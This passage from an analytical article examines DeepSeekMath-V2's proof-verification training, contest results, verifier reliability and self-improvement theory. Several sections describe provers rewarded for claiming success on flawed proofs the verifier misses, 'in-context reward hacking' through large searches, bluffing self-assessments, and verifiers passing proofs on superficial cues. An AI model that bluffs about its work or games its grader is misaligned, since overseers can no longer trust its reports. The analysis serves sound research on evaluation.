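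The smaller term matters most on problems too hard for the prover. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, a reward for the proof alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from. But if two of the eight include an accurate self-analysis and the other six are presented as correct, the two get 0.24 and the six get 0. GRPO then reinforces those two as strongly as it would two correct proofs out of eight, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight. The prover can therefore learn to recognize failed proofs from problems it never solves.

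### When the verifier misses the flaw

The formula compares the prover's score with the verifier's score, and the verifier can be wrong. Suppose the verifier misses the 4 × 6 error and gives the proof a score of 1. A prover that also scores the proof 1 gets a reward of 0.76 + 0.24 = 1. A prover that scores it 0 and explains the error gets 0.76, even if meta-verification confirms that the error is real, because the meta-verification score is multiplied by R_score, which is 0.

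The reward therefore favours honesty only about flaws that the verifier detects. If the verifier misses a flaw, the prover is penalized for admitting it, although the prompt that asks for honesty warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" This follows from the reward formula, and Shao and colleagues report no experiment that measures how often it happens in training.

When the verifier misses a flaw in one proof, the miss can also affect the rest of the group. For example, a prover might write eight flawed proofs of the same problem and honestly score seven of them 0. The verifier catches the flaws in those seven, so each earns a reward of 0.24. The eighth claims success and gets past the verifier, so it earns 1. GRPO reinforces the eighth as strongly as any lone false accept in a group of eight, and gives each honest attempt an advantage of about −0.38. The update makes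 the seven honest responses less likely, even though the prover assessed those proofs correctly.

The reward can also favor claiming success when the prover suspects a flaw but can't identify it. Suppose the verifier scores 40% of a certain kind of proof as 1 and the rest as 0, and the prover can't tell which are which. If the prover claims success every time, its average reward is 0.40. If it scores them all 0, its average reward is 0.304 plus 0.144 times the average R_meta on the proofs that fail. That exceeds 0.40 only if the average R_meta is above two thirds, so the prover has to identify the real flaw most of the time.

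### Revising one proof several times

A single response from DeepSeekMath-V2 can contain about 128,000 tokens, which is often too few for a hard olympiad problem. According to Shao and colleagues, the trained prover then identifies its proof as invalid but has no room left to fix everything. They address this with sequential refinement, in which the prover receives its previous proof and self-analysis as input and writes a new version, repeating this until it gives its proof a score of 1 or reaches the limit on attempts.

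They tested this on the 31 problems of the 2024 IMO Shortlist, the candidate problems for the contest. They ran 32 independent threads per problem and varied the limit on attempts from one (no revision) to eight. They marked each thread's final proof by a majority vote over 32 analyses by DeepSeekMath-V2's final verifier.

The average score rose substantially as the limit increased. The team also picked the best of the 32 proofs for each problem using the prover's own scores, and the chosen proofs scored significantly higher than the average thread. Shao and colleagues conclude that the prover can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones.

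The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because training had rewarded the prover for predicting scores from this line of verifiers. Agreement between the two therefore partly shows that training worked. A flaw that both models miss counts as a success in both measurements. If human experts had marked even a sample of the chosen proofs, the result would be better evidence of whether the proofs are correct and would depend less on how well the two models agree.

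### Searching through thousands of proofs

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a much larger search, with the final model as both prover and verifier:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem, then 64 analyses of each proof.
2. The search picks the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of these with eight of its analyses, giving preference to those that report flaws.
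4. From each pair, the model writes one revised proof, which joins the pool.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

Every full round produces 64 × 8 = 512 revised proofs. Sixteen rounds would produce 8,192, and if each proof also gets 64 analyses, a single problem can take more than half a million analyses. The exact number is uncertain because *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an NVIDIA paper that reuses this search, gives DeepSeek's default settings as 128 initial proofs and the top 32 for revision, which differ from the settings in DeepSeek's paper.

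Several analyses of the same proof are useful here because they can point to different flaws, and each leads to a separate revision. But the published description of the search includes no meta-verification step, so the prover may face invented objections while revising.

Requiring 64 passes out of 64 is much stricter than the five out of five in Huang and Yang's pipeline, but a search that generates thousands of proofs and keeps those the verifier rates highly may still select one with a flaw the verifier can't detect. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a cheaper search pipeline for competition mathematics, suggests treating disagreement between automatic and human marks as a possible sign of such "in-context reward hacking". Any claim about what the search achieved therefore needs human marking of the final proofs.

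### The contest results and who marked them

For each contest problem, Shao and colleagues had experts mark the proof that scored highest in the search. They report that the model completely solved five problems at IMO 2025 for 35 of 42 points, the same score Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved that summer. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), it solved four of six problems and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it solved 11 of 12 problems and made minor errors on the other. It scored 118 out of 120 points, while the top human score was 90.

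DeepseekMath-V2 scored 99.0% on the basic half of IMO-ProofBench and 61.9% on the advanced half, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, which gives the values for a chart in the DeepSeek paper. The Gemini Deep Think system that won gold at the IMO had scored 89.0% and 65.7%.

| Test | Method | Result | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | Single attempts | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier |
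| IMO Shortlist 2024 | Up to 8 attempts in sequence | Scores rose with more attempts | DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier |
| IMO 2025 | Large search | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% | Experts engaged by DeepSeek |
| CMO 2024 | Large search | 4 of 6 problems and partial credit, 73.8% | Experts engaged by DeepSeek |
| Putnam 2024 | Large search | 118/120 | Experts engaged by DeepSeek |
| IMO-ProofBench | Large search | 99.0% basic, 61.9% advanced | Experts engaged by DeepSeek |

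None of these marks came from contest officials. Official IMO graders did mark the proofs of the later NVIDIA system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). When MathArena entered the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition, the official jury marked the solutions without knowing that a language model had written them. Shao and colleagues don't say how many experts marked each proof, or whether those experts knew which system had written it.

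The comparison with Deep Think on IMO-ProofBench is also less reliable because two different groups did the marking. DeepSeek's experts followed the benchmark's guidelines, but the gap on the advanced half is only 8 points out of 210, so a few disagreements about whether a proof deserves a 6 or a 1 could reverse it. Automatic marking doesn't resolve the uncertainty either, since NVIDIA's first rescoring gave DeepSeekMath-V2 a higher score of 73.8% on that half.

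The model may also have seen some of the problems before. All three contests were over before DeepSeek released the model, and its training problems came from online collections of past contests. The paper doesn't mention removing the test contests or close variants of their problems. The advanced half of IMO-ProofBench is a better test in this respect because 18 of its problems were new, but DeepSeek reports only the total for that half. A breakdown would be valuable because Luong and colleagues found that Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the 2025 USA olympiad problems and 11.1% on the new ones.

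### How much came from training

All the expert-marked results come from the large search, so they reflect the combined effect of training and search. The best evidence on training alone is the in-house test, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 and its two competitors each made eight separate attempts at every problem, without revision. The problems are comparable to those of China's national high-school league, which is easier than the IMO. Each proof was graded as correct or incorrect by majority vote across eight analyses. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored highest in algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics and inequalities.

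The choice of grader favours DeepSeek's model, though, because only that model was trained to write proofs that DeepSeek's verifiers accept. Some of its lead may come from matching what those verifiers score highly, such as a certain level of detail. The comparison also leaves out DeepSeek's model from before the proof training. Including it would have given a more direct estimate of what the training added.

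As for the search, the Shortlist experiment shows that revision raises scores when the same trained model does the revising. But the experiment also relies on DeepSeek's verifier, and it doesn't show how much an untrained model would gain from the same number of attempts. Shao and colleagues give no expert-marked score for single attempts at the contest problems, so we can't tell how many of the 35 points at the IMO came from training and how many from search.

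Some evidence suggests that the prover became more honest. Shao and colleagues report that it "typically" identified the real flaws in its proofs when it hadn't fully solved a problem. That is a clear change from the bluffing that Petrov and colleagues found in models from early 2025. However, the prover failed to fully solve only four problems across the three contests, and the paper gives no count of accurate and inaccurate self-assessments. It also reports that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, but this doesn't show how many flawed proofs passed too.

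Even if the prover does assess its own proofs honestly, the reward may not be the cause. The prover started from a model trained as a verifier, and its prompt asked for a faithful assessment. Training two provers from the same starting point, one with the self-verification term in the reward and one without it, would separate the reward's effect from these other influences. Shao and colleagues report no such comparison, and NVIDIA later removed the term from its own version of the training.

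If Huang and Yang's own assessment is right, their pipeline solved as many IMO 2025 problems as DeepSeekMath-V2, so a strong score doesn't require DeepSeek's particular training. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, the pipeline scored 24.8%, far below DeepSeekMath-V2's 61.9%, but the two systems differ in their underlying model and search size as well as in proof training.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* used existing Gemini models without training them further, though Google may have already trained them on proofs. Human experts graded one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, and the better run outscored both DeepSeekMath-V2 and the gold-medal Deep Think system on the advanced half.

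## What theory says about repeated checking and a shrinking gap

Automatic labels are useful only while the verifier can separate the prover's sound proofs from its flawed ones. This gets harder as the prover improves, and a formula shows how much harder.

### The gap as a formula

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the generation-verification gap as the increase in a model's average score from filtering or reweighting its responses according to a verifier's judgements.

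For proofs, count a sound one as 1 and a flawed one as 0, so the average is the share of sound proofs. Suppose a share c of a prover's attempts at a problem are correct, and the verifier accepts correct proofs at rate t and flawed ones at rate f. Out of all attempts, ct are correct and accepted, and (1 − c)f are flawed and accepted. An accepted proof is therefore correct with probability

ct / (ct + (1 − c)f),

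and the gap is this probability minus c. Some algebra turns that into c(1 − c)(t − f) / (ct + (1 − c)f). The gap is positive only if t is larger than f, and it disappears when the attempts are all correct or all flawed.

Here are some invented numbers for a prover early and late in training:

| | c | t | f | Accepted proofs that are correct | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prover | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
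| Better prover, flaws as visible as before | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Better prover, subtler flaws | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The gap falls from 0.47 to 0.11 partly because fewer errors remain. When 60% of the proofs are already correct, even a perfect verifier can add only 0.4, and this alone lowers the gap to 0.32. That part of the fall is a sign of success. The rest, from 0.32 to 0.11, comes from errors that are harder to detect, and it means the verifier is getting worse at telling the prover's correct proofs from its incorrect ones.

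Song and colleagues make the same distinction using a model that is 99% accurate. Such a model can gain at most 0.01, and its remaining errors are probably subtle enough to need a very strong verifier. They therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible on that problem. In the table, the relative gap rises when only the number of errors changes and drops sharply when the errors become harder to see.

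The difference t − f also determines how much a prover can learn from the verifier's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain why in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. If errors depend only on whether a response is correct, a correct response earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. Subtracting the group mean removes the reward they share, leaving a signal proportional to t − f. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales it further.) In the example, the signal falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

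Song and colleagues found this pattern when they paired models of different sizes as generator and verifier. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator when the other model was held fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a starker result from Zhou and colleagues, whose verifier rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones.

A gap can arise because checking a solution is easier than finding one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this kind of gap computational, and distinguish it from gaps in recalling facts and in judging style. But the gap is not guaranteed, because a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues gave models 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, which anyone can check by reading the rows, columns and blocks. The largest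 Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved about 9% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing.

### What 64 checks can find

If one check is likely to miss a flaw, running more checks should help. Suppose each check of a flawed proof detects the flaw with probability q, independently of the others. Then all n checks miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.2 and n is 64, this is 0.8⁶⁴, or about 6 in ten million.

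That calculation assumes every flawed proof has the same q, which is implausible. A verifier might catch a sign error on most readings but almost never notice that a theorem's conditions don't hold. We can allow for this by drawing each proof's q from a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(0.5, 2) has a mean of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, as before, but puts much of its weight near zero, so about 15% of flawed proofs have a q below 0.01.

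The chance that all 64 checks miss a flaw now has to be calculated one check at a time. The first check misses with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. A miss is evidence that the flaw is hard to see, so the distribution of q for that proof changes from Beta(0.5, 2) to Beta(0.5, 3), and the next check misses with probability 3/3.5 = 0.857. After i misses, the chance of another is (2 + i)/(2.5 + i), which reaches 0.992 at the 64th check. Multiplying the 64 probabilities gives 0.164, so about 16% of flawed proofs pass every check.

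A blind spot, a kind of flaw that the verifier misses however often it checks, is worse still. If a share b of flawed proofs have q = 0, the share of flawed proofs that pass never falls below b. The table compares the three cases. In the last column, 10% of flawed proofs fall in a blind spot and a check catches each of the others with probability 2/9, so the average q is again 0.2.

| Number of checks | Flawed proofs that pass all of them: same q for all | q varies as Beta(0.5, 2) | 10% in a blind spot |
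|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| 16 | 3% | 32% | 12% |
| 64 | Under 0.0001% | 16% | 10% |
| 256 | Practically none | 8% | 10% |

When q varies in this way, the share falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many checks. With a blind spot, going from 64 checks to 256 does not reduce the share.

All three cases look the same after one analysis, so a developer who knows only that a single analysis catches 20% of flaws can't predict what share 64 analyses will catch. Measuring that requires running many analyses on the same flawed proofs. The flaws have to come from a source other than the verifier, because a test built from flaws the verifier found would leave out the ones it misses.

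### What repeated checking costs

More checks also produce more invented flaws. Suppose each analysis of a correct proof independently has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there. The probability that 64 analyses raise no objection is then 0.98⁶⁴, or 27%. If one objection were enough for a low label, 73% of correct proofs would be mislabeled.

DeepSeek's two defences are meta-verification and the threshold k of confirmed objections. Suppose a single meta-verification is right 80% of the time, whether the flaw is real or invented. A majority of three then confirms a real flaw about 90% of the time and an invented one about 10% of the time, as long as their errors are independent. The chance that an analysis yields a confirmed but invented flaw falls from 2% to 0.2%. If every objection comes with a score of 0, the results over 64 analyses are:

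| What it takes to label a proof as flawed | Correct proofs that get the label |
|---|---|
| 1 objection | 73% |
| 2 objections | 37% |
| 1 confirmed objection | 12% |
| 2 confirmed objections | 0.7% |

Neither defence is enough alone, but together they work well with these numbers. If two confirmed objections are required to label a proof incorrect, 88% of correct proofs get a label of 1, and about 11% get no label because they have only one confirmed objection.

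The same rule also lets subtle flaws through. If a single analysis catches a real flaw 20% of the time, 64 analyses will almost certainly produce at least two confirmed objections. If it catches the flaw only 2% of the time, the proof gets a low label in 32% of cases, no label in 37%, and a label of 1 in the remaining 31%. At the 2% rate, analyses report the real flaw no more often than they report invented flaws in correct proofs. Counting objections can't distinguish real flaws from invented ones in this case, so the label depends entirely on the meta-verifier.

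The calculation also assumes that the verifier reports nonexistent flaws at random. But a correct proof may contain an unusual step that the verifier wrongly flags nearly every time, and extra analyses then only repeat the same objection. The same model writes the meta-verifications, so they may well confirm the error.

A stricter alternative is the unanimity rule, which accepts a proof only if every check does, as in the stopping test of DeepSeek's search. Suppose 60% of the proofs are correct, each analysis wrongly objects to 2% of correct proofs, and q follows the Beta distribution above. A single check gives a gap of 0.05. Requiring 64 passes raises it to 0.12 but rejects 73% of the correct proofs. If every flaw had the same q of 0.2, requiring 64 passes would give a gap of almost 0.40, the maximum possible. The benefit of strictness thus depends mostly on the flaws that are hardest to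 detect. Gupta and Joshi report a related theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues, in which the accuracy that sampling and filtering can reach depends on how the verifier behaves when it makes almost no false accepts. Measurements made with little compute can't predict that accuracy.

### Votes that err together

When checks tend to fail on the same proofs, their errors are correlated. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. If each of n votes has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

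m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. For the Beta(0.5, 2) example, the correlation between two checks of the same flawed proof is 1/(0.5 + 2 + 1), or about 0.29. The 64 checks are worth 3.4 independent ones, and no number of checks would be worth more than 3.5.

The figure of 3.4 independent checks describes the average of the votes and shouldn't be used for other rules. Putting it into the earlier formula would suggest that 47% of flawed proofs pass unnoticed, when the true figure is 16%. Repeated checking loses less of its benefit under a rule that acts on a few confirmed objections than under a majority vote, because the rule can catch a flaw even when only a minority of checks find it.

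*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items was scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula, the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models of the same sort could not raise that above about 2.6.

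The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

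These sentence pairs are very different from olympiad proofs. Some are ambiguous, so a model may count as wrong for taking a defensible minority view. But when Kohli considered only the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. He also tested different models once each, while DeepSeek samples one model many times. Copies of one model share all their training, so their errors could easily be more correlated than those of nine different models, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

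*CARE*, a method for combining several judges' scores, attributes correlated errors to shared influences such as a bias toward long answers. A proof verifier with this bias could pass long, fluent proofs on all 64 of its readings.

Varying the method of checking may do more than repeating it. Song and colleagues had models verify responses by the probability they gave to the word "Correct", by a reasoned yes-or-no verdict, and by a reasoned score out of 10. For the largest Qwen-2 model, these methods gave gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points. Keeping only the responses that passed all three checks raised the gap to 3.7. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it came from combining checks that performed about equally well alone.

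### Can a model learn from its own labels?

DeepSeek also trains on the labels, and it isn't obvious that a model can learn anything from labels it produced itself.

Song and colleagues tried a simple version on grade-school problems. Models with 7 to 72 billion parameters wrote solutions, judged them and trained on the ones they accepted. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same pace for every size. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many attempts, because training had removed some rare correct solutions that they failed to recognize. DeepSeek's cycle might postpone this because it trains the verifier as well as the prover and checks each proof many times. Song and colleagues had the resources for only one verification per solution.

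*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains what such training can do. By a basic theorem of information theory, processing data can't create information that the data didn't contain, so self-training can't give a model knowledge it lacks. But the model may have knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract. For example, it may recognize a good response but need a thousand attempts to write one. Training on the attempts it rates highest makes such responses likely on the first try, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. The model does the long search once, during training, and doesn't have to repeat it for each later answer.

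Sharpening works only if the model sometimes produces the best response. The theory measures this with a coverage coefficient, the average over problems of 1 divided by the probability of the best response. If that probability is 1/10 on half of the problems and 1/10,000 on the other half, the coefficient is 5,005, almost all of it from the harder half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and evaluates them needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes succeed with fewer samples.

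In this theory, the "best" response is the one the model rates highest. The theory's proofs use the simplest possible rating, which is the probability the model gives to the whole response. Huang and colleagues assume that highly rated answers tend to be good, and cite earlier successes of self-training as evidence. If the proof that a verifier rates highest for some theorem contains a flaw that the verifier can't detect, successful sharpening will make the prover write that flawed proof more reliably.

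DeepSeek's cycle also sharpens the verifier, and the invented numbers from before illustrate which verdicts it would learn. If a single analysis catches a flaw 20% of the time, the proof almost always gets a low label, so training teaches the verifier to catch that flaw in a single analysis. At 2%, low labels and labels of 1 are about equally common. At 0.5%, the proof gets a label of 1 in 75% of cases and a low label in 3%. Retraining would therefore make the verifier better at catching flaws it already catches fairly often and worse at catching those it hardly ever catches. This leaves out generalization, since a verifier that learns to check the conditions of one theorem may start checking those of others, which could raise the catch rate for some flaws above the threshold in the next round.

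Judgements that take less computation can be very useful even if they contain no new information. Theorems add no information to the axioms they follow from, yet people have to work to find them. But the information limit does rule out any guarantee that the cycle will correct a mistaken standard of proof, because the labels come from that same standard.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe the course of such training over time, in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They borrow from physics the idea that a difference in level drives a flow. Let S be the uncertainty of the model's ordinary responses, and V the uncertainty of the responses it picks with the help of its own verification, where lower is better. In their model, both fall at rates proportional to a driving force E that grows with the gap S − V:

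dS/dt = −pE and dV/dt = −vE.

They assume that verification starts ahead but ordinary responses improve faster, so p is larger than v. The gap then shrinks at rate (p − v)E. If E is roughly linear in the gap, all the quantities approach their limits exponentially.

Suppose S starts at 10 and V at 8, and the gap closes completely. The total fall in S is the initial gap times p/(p − v). If verification doesn't improve at all (v = 0), S falls by 2 and stops at 8. If v is half of p, S falls by 4, because V is also falling. If v is three quarters of p, S falls by 8. How far S can fall therefore depends heavily on how much the verifier improves as the gap closes, which the theory takes from the data and doesn't explain.

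Exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainties well over ten rounds of training with small models. One of these models, Phi-4-mini, improved from 30% to 45% on competition-style problems from its training set. But many processes level off in roughly this way, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular cause. Uncertainty is also a risky proxy for ability, because a prover that writes the same flawed proof with complete confidence has very low uncertainty.

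Sun and colleagues also account for new information. They replaced some of the self-selected training responses with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, and represented this in the equations as a boost to the verifier. On the competition-style problems, this raised the final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a small Llama model. Whether the outside answers came early, late or evenly spread made little difference. On its own, that result would support DeepSeek's decision to use its experts first and then stop. However, the equations assume that outside data is equally useful at every stage. Labels on proofs go out of date as the prover changes, so late ones may be more useful.

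In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove stronger guarantees by assuming more. Their verifier reads an argument step by step, and after each of its verdicts an oracle, such as a human expert, identifies the first faulty step. The oracle's labels therefore add new information at every round, which self-made labels can't do. They also assume that some verifier in the class they consider agrees with the oracle on every step.

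A verifier trained this way can greatly improve a weak prover. Suppose that, after any correct beginning, a prover has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step that leads towards a solution. Its chance of completing a 20-step proof is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the prover gets up to ten tries per step, its chance of getting through a step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing the proof rises to 98%. With an imperfect verifier, the rate of wrong proofs depends on how often the verifier accepts a bad step. Rejecting a good step does less harm, because the prover can usually try again.

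Requiring that the verifier never accept a bad step can greatly increase the number of mistakes made during learning, though. With 1,024 candidate verifiers, a learner that may either accept bad steps or reject good ones makes on the order of 10 mistakes before finding the right verifier. A learner that may never accept a bad step can make as many as 1,023. In the class of verifiers Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing a single false accept reduces the total to one mistake.

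Their work also supports DeepSeek's practice of labelling fresh proofs. They find that a verifier trained only on records of an expert checking the same prover can accept bad steps far more often than one that gets feedback on the arguments its own verdicts lead to. If the verifier trained on records wrongly rejects a good step, the prover tries something else and may make a kind of error that never appears in those records.

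In DeepSeek's last two rounds the proofs were fresh, but no oracle labelled them, so these guarantees don't cover those rounds. Balcan and colleagues give one way to train without an expert, which is to supply every correct solution to each problem in advance. That could work for tasks with only a few valid solutions, but an olympiad problem usually has many correct proofs, and each can be written in countless ways.

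## How well verifiers agree with human graders

The calculations above used invented values for t and f, the shares of correct and flawed proofs that a verifier accepts. Several research groups have measured both rates by running verifiers on proofs that people had graded. They call t the true positive rate (TPR) and report 1 − f, the share of flawed proofs that the verifier rejects, as the true negative rate (TNR).

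### High accuracy without any mathematics

The Open Proof Corpus, which Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues released in June 2025, was the first large set of human verdicts for training proof verifiers. Its test set has 292 model-written proofs, each with a human label of correct or incorrect. The verifiers read the problem and the proof without a reference solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the label on 85.4% of the proofs, OpenAI's o3 on 83.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 70.6% and GPT-4.1 on 61.4%. The human graders were an estimated 90.4% accurate.

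*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, November 2025) showed that a verifier can reach some of these figures without evaluating a proof's reasoning. The paper tested a rule that accepts a proof only if its text contains three dashes in a row and the problem does not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, put dashes between sections. A tiny neural network given only a numerical summary of each text was right 75.3% of the time.

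None of this proves that Gemini or o3 relied on such cues, but training on these labels rewards a verifier for learning the cues. Strong verifiers are also hard to compare on this test, because OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 87.7% with a majority vote of eight, so close to the human figure that many of its remaining disagreements could be the graders' mistakes.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and flawed proofs, so more recent tests report balanced F1, the harmonic mean mentioned earlier:

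balanced F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR).

A verifier that accepts every correct proof but rejects only 20% of the flawed ones has a plain average of 60 and a balanced F1 of 33. A verifier that decides by coin toss gets 50 on both measures. Balanced F1 doesn't show which rate is lower, so it helps to look at both rates.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

For Hard2Verify, published in October 2025, Pandit and colleagues collected solutions to 80 problems from ten recent contests. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, worked with the official solutions beside them. The verifiers had no reference. A solution counted as correct only if every step did, and the published rates imply that 42 solutions passed and 158 failed. Converted into counts, some of the results are:

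| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions accepted (of 158) | Flawed solutions with the first error located | Balanced F1 for verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 107 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 81 | 85.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 32 | 81 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 38 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 10 | 33.6 |

GPT-5 did well on verdicts, although 10 of the 46 solutions it accepted were flawed. It was less accurate at locating errors. In 41 of the 148 flawed solutions it rejected, the first step it marked as wrong wasn't the first step the annotators had marked. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93 flawed solutions and located the first error in 38. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because a verifier that misses an early slip but catches a serious error later has still found a real flaw. In other cases, the verifier must have objected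 to a sound step in a solution that was wrong elsewhere.

Such objections are of no use for automatic labelling, because a meta-verifier that works properly rejects them.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tests verifiers' reasons directly. It contains 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof up to its first fatal error and also recorded any smaller, recoverable errors before it. In one problem, the model had to prove that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. It showed that a shortest curve would have to be a circle and concluded that the circle is the shortest. The experts marked that step as fatal because the model never proved that a shortest curve exists. They also recorded a harmless mix-up of sign conventions a few steps earlier.

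The verifiers again had no reference solution. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each verifier's analysis with the experts' notes. On a flawed proof, a verifier scored 1 for finding every relevant error, 0.75 for finding the main one, 0.5 for rejecting the proof with poor reasons, and 0 for accepting it.

| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Balanced F1, verdicts only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
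|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

Four of the eleven verifiers accepted most of the flawed proofs. Grading the verifiers' reasons as well as their verdicts lowered balanced F1 by an average of 9 points. Nearly all of that drop came from the flawed proofs, since a verifier that accepts a correct proof has no flaws to explain. Even the top score of 65.1 is generous, because a verifier that rejects a flawed proof for entirely false reasons still gets half credit.

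The scoring instructions also set a strict standard, under which a proof is correct only if the experts recorded no errors, even recoverable ones. Some of the "flawed" proofs that verifiers accepted may therefore contain only minor errors, such as a slip in notation.

GPT-OSS-120B had two roles in this experiment. As a verifier, it accepted 61% of the flawed proofs. As the judge of other models' analyses, it had the experts' notes and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. Judging a reported flaw is easy when the notes already identify the real one. DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't have such notes, so the 96.7% is little evidence of how well it works.

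### Good provers are not always good verifiers

Evidence is mixed on whether better provers make better verifiers without special training. Kong and colleagues compared eleven models on 31 doctoral-level problems, both as provers and as verifiers of other proofs. The better provers were better at rejecting flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but they also tended to reject more correct ones, so proving ability correlated only weakly with balanced F1 (0.21).

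GPT-5.5, the best prover, wrongly rejected 95 correct proofs across the whole test set. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a gap. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker model, rejected only 17 correct proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5.

Kong and colleagues also compared the kinds of error GPT-5.5 made in its own proofs with the kinds it missed when grading. Faulty reasoning or incomplete structure was the problem in 30% of its own failed proofs but 88% of the flawed proofs it accepted. They infer that avoiding an error is a different skill from detecting it. That may be true, but these percentages are weak evidence for it, because the errors a verifier misses depend on which errors the proofs contain, and other models wrote many of the proofs it graded. Measuring what share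 of each kind of error GPT-5.5 catches would settle the question.

In 2025, Pandit and colleagues reported a more hopeful comparison, which they took as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and on most problems they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, this standard is easy to meet. If 60% of a solution's steps are correct, a verifier that approves every step judges 60% of them correctly, so it matches the prover without finding an error. It beats the prover if it catches even one error and rejects no correct steps.

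### Strictness has a price

Changing a verifier's instructions can make it more lenient or stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B with two different prompts on 204 proofs from 2025 contests. Most of the proofs had been graded by at least two people or accepted by contest officials. One prompt, from the Open Proof Corpus, sets the threshold for accepting a proof at 5 points out of 7. The other is the strict-grader prompt from Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline. Each verdict was the majority of five judgments.

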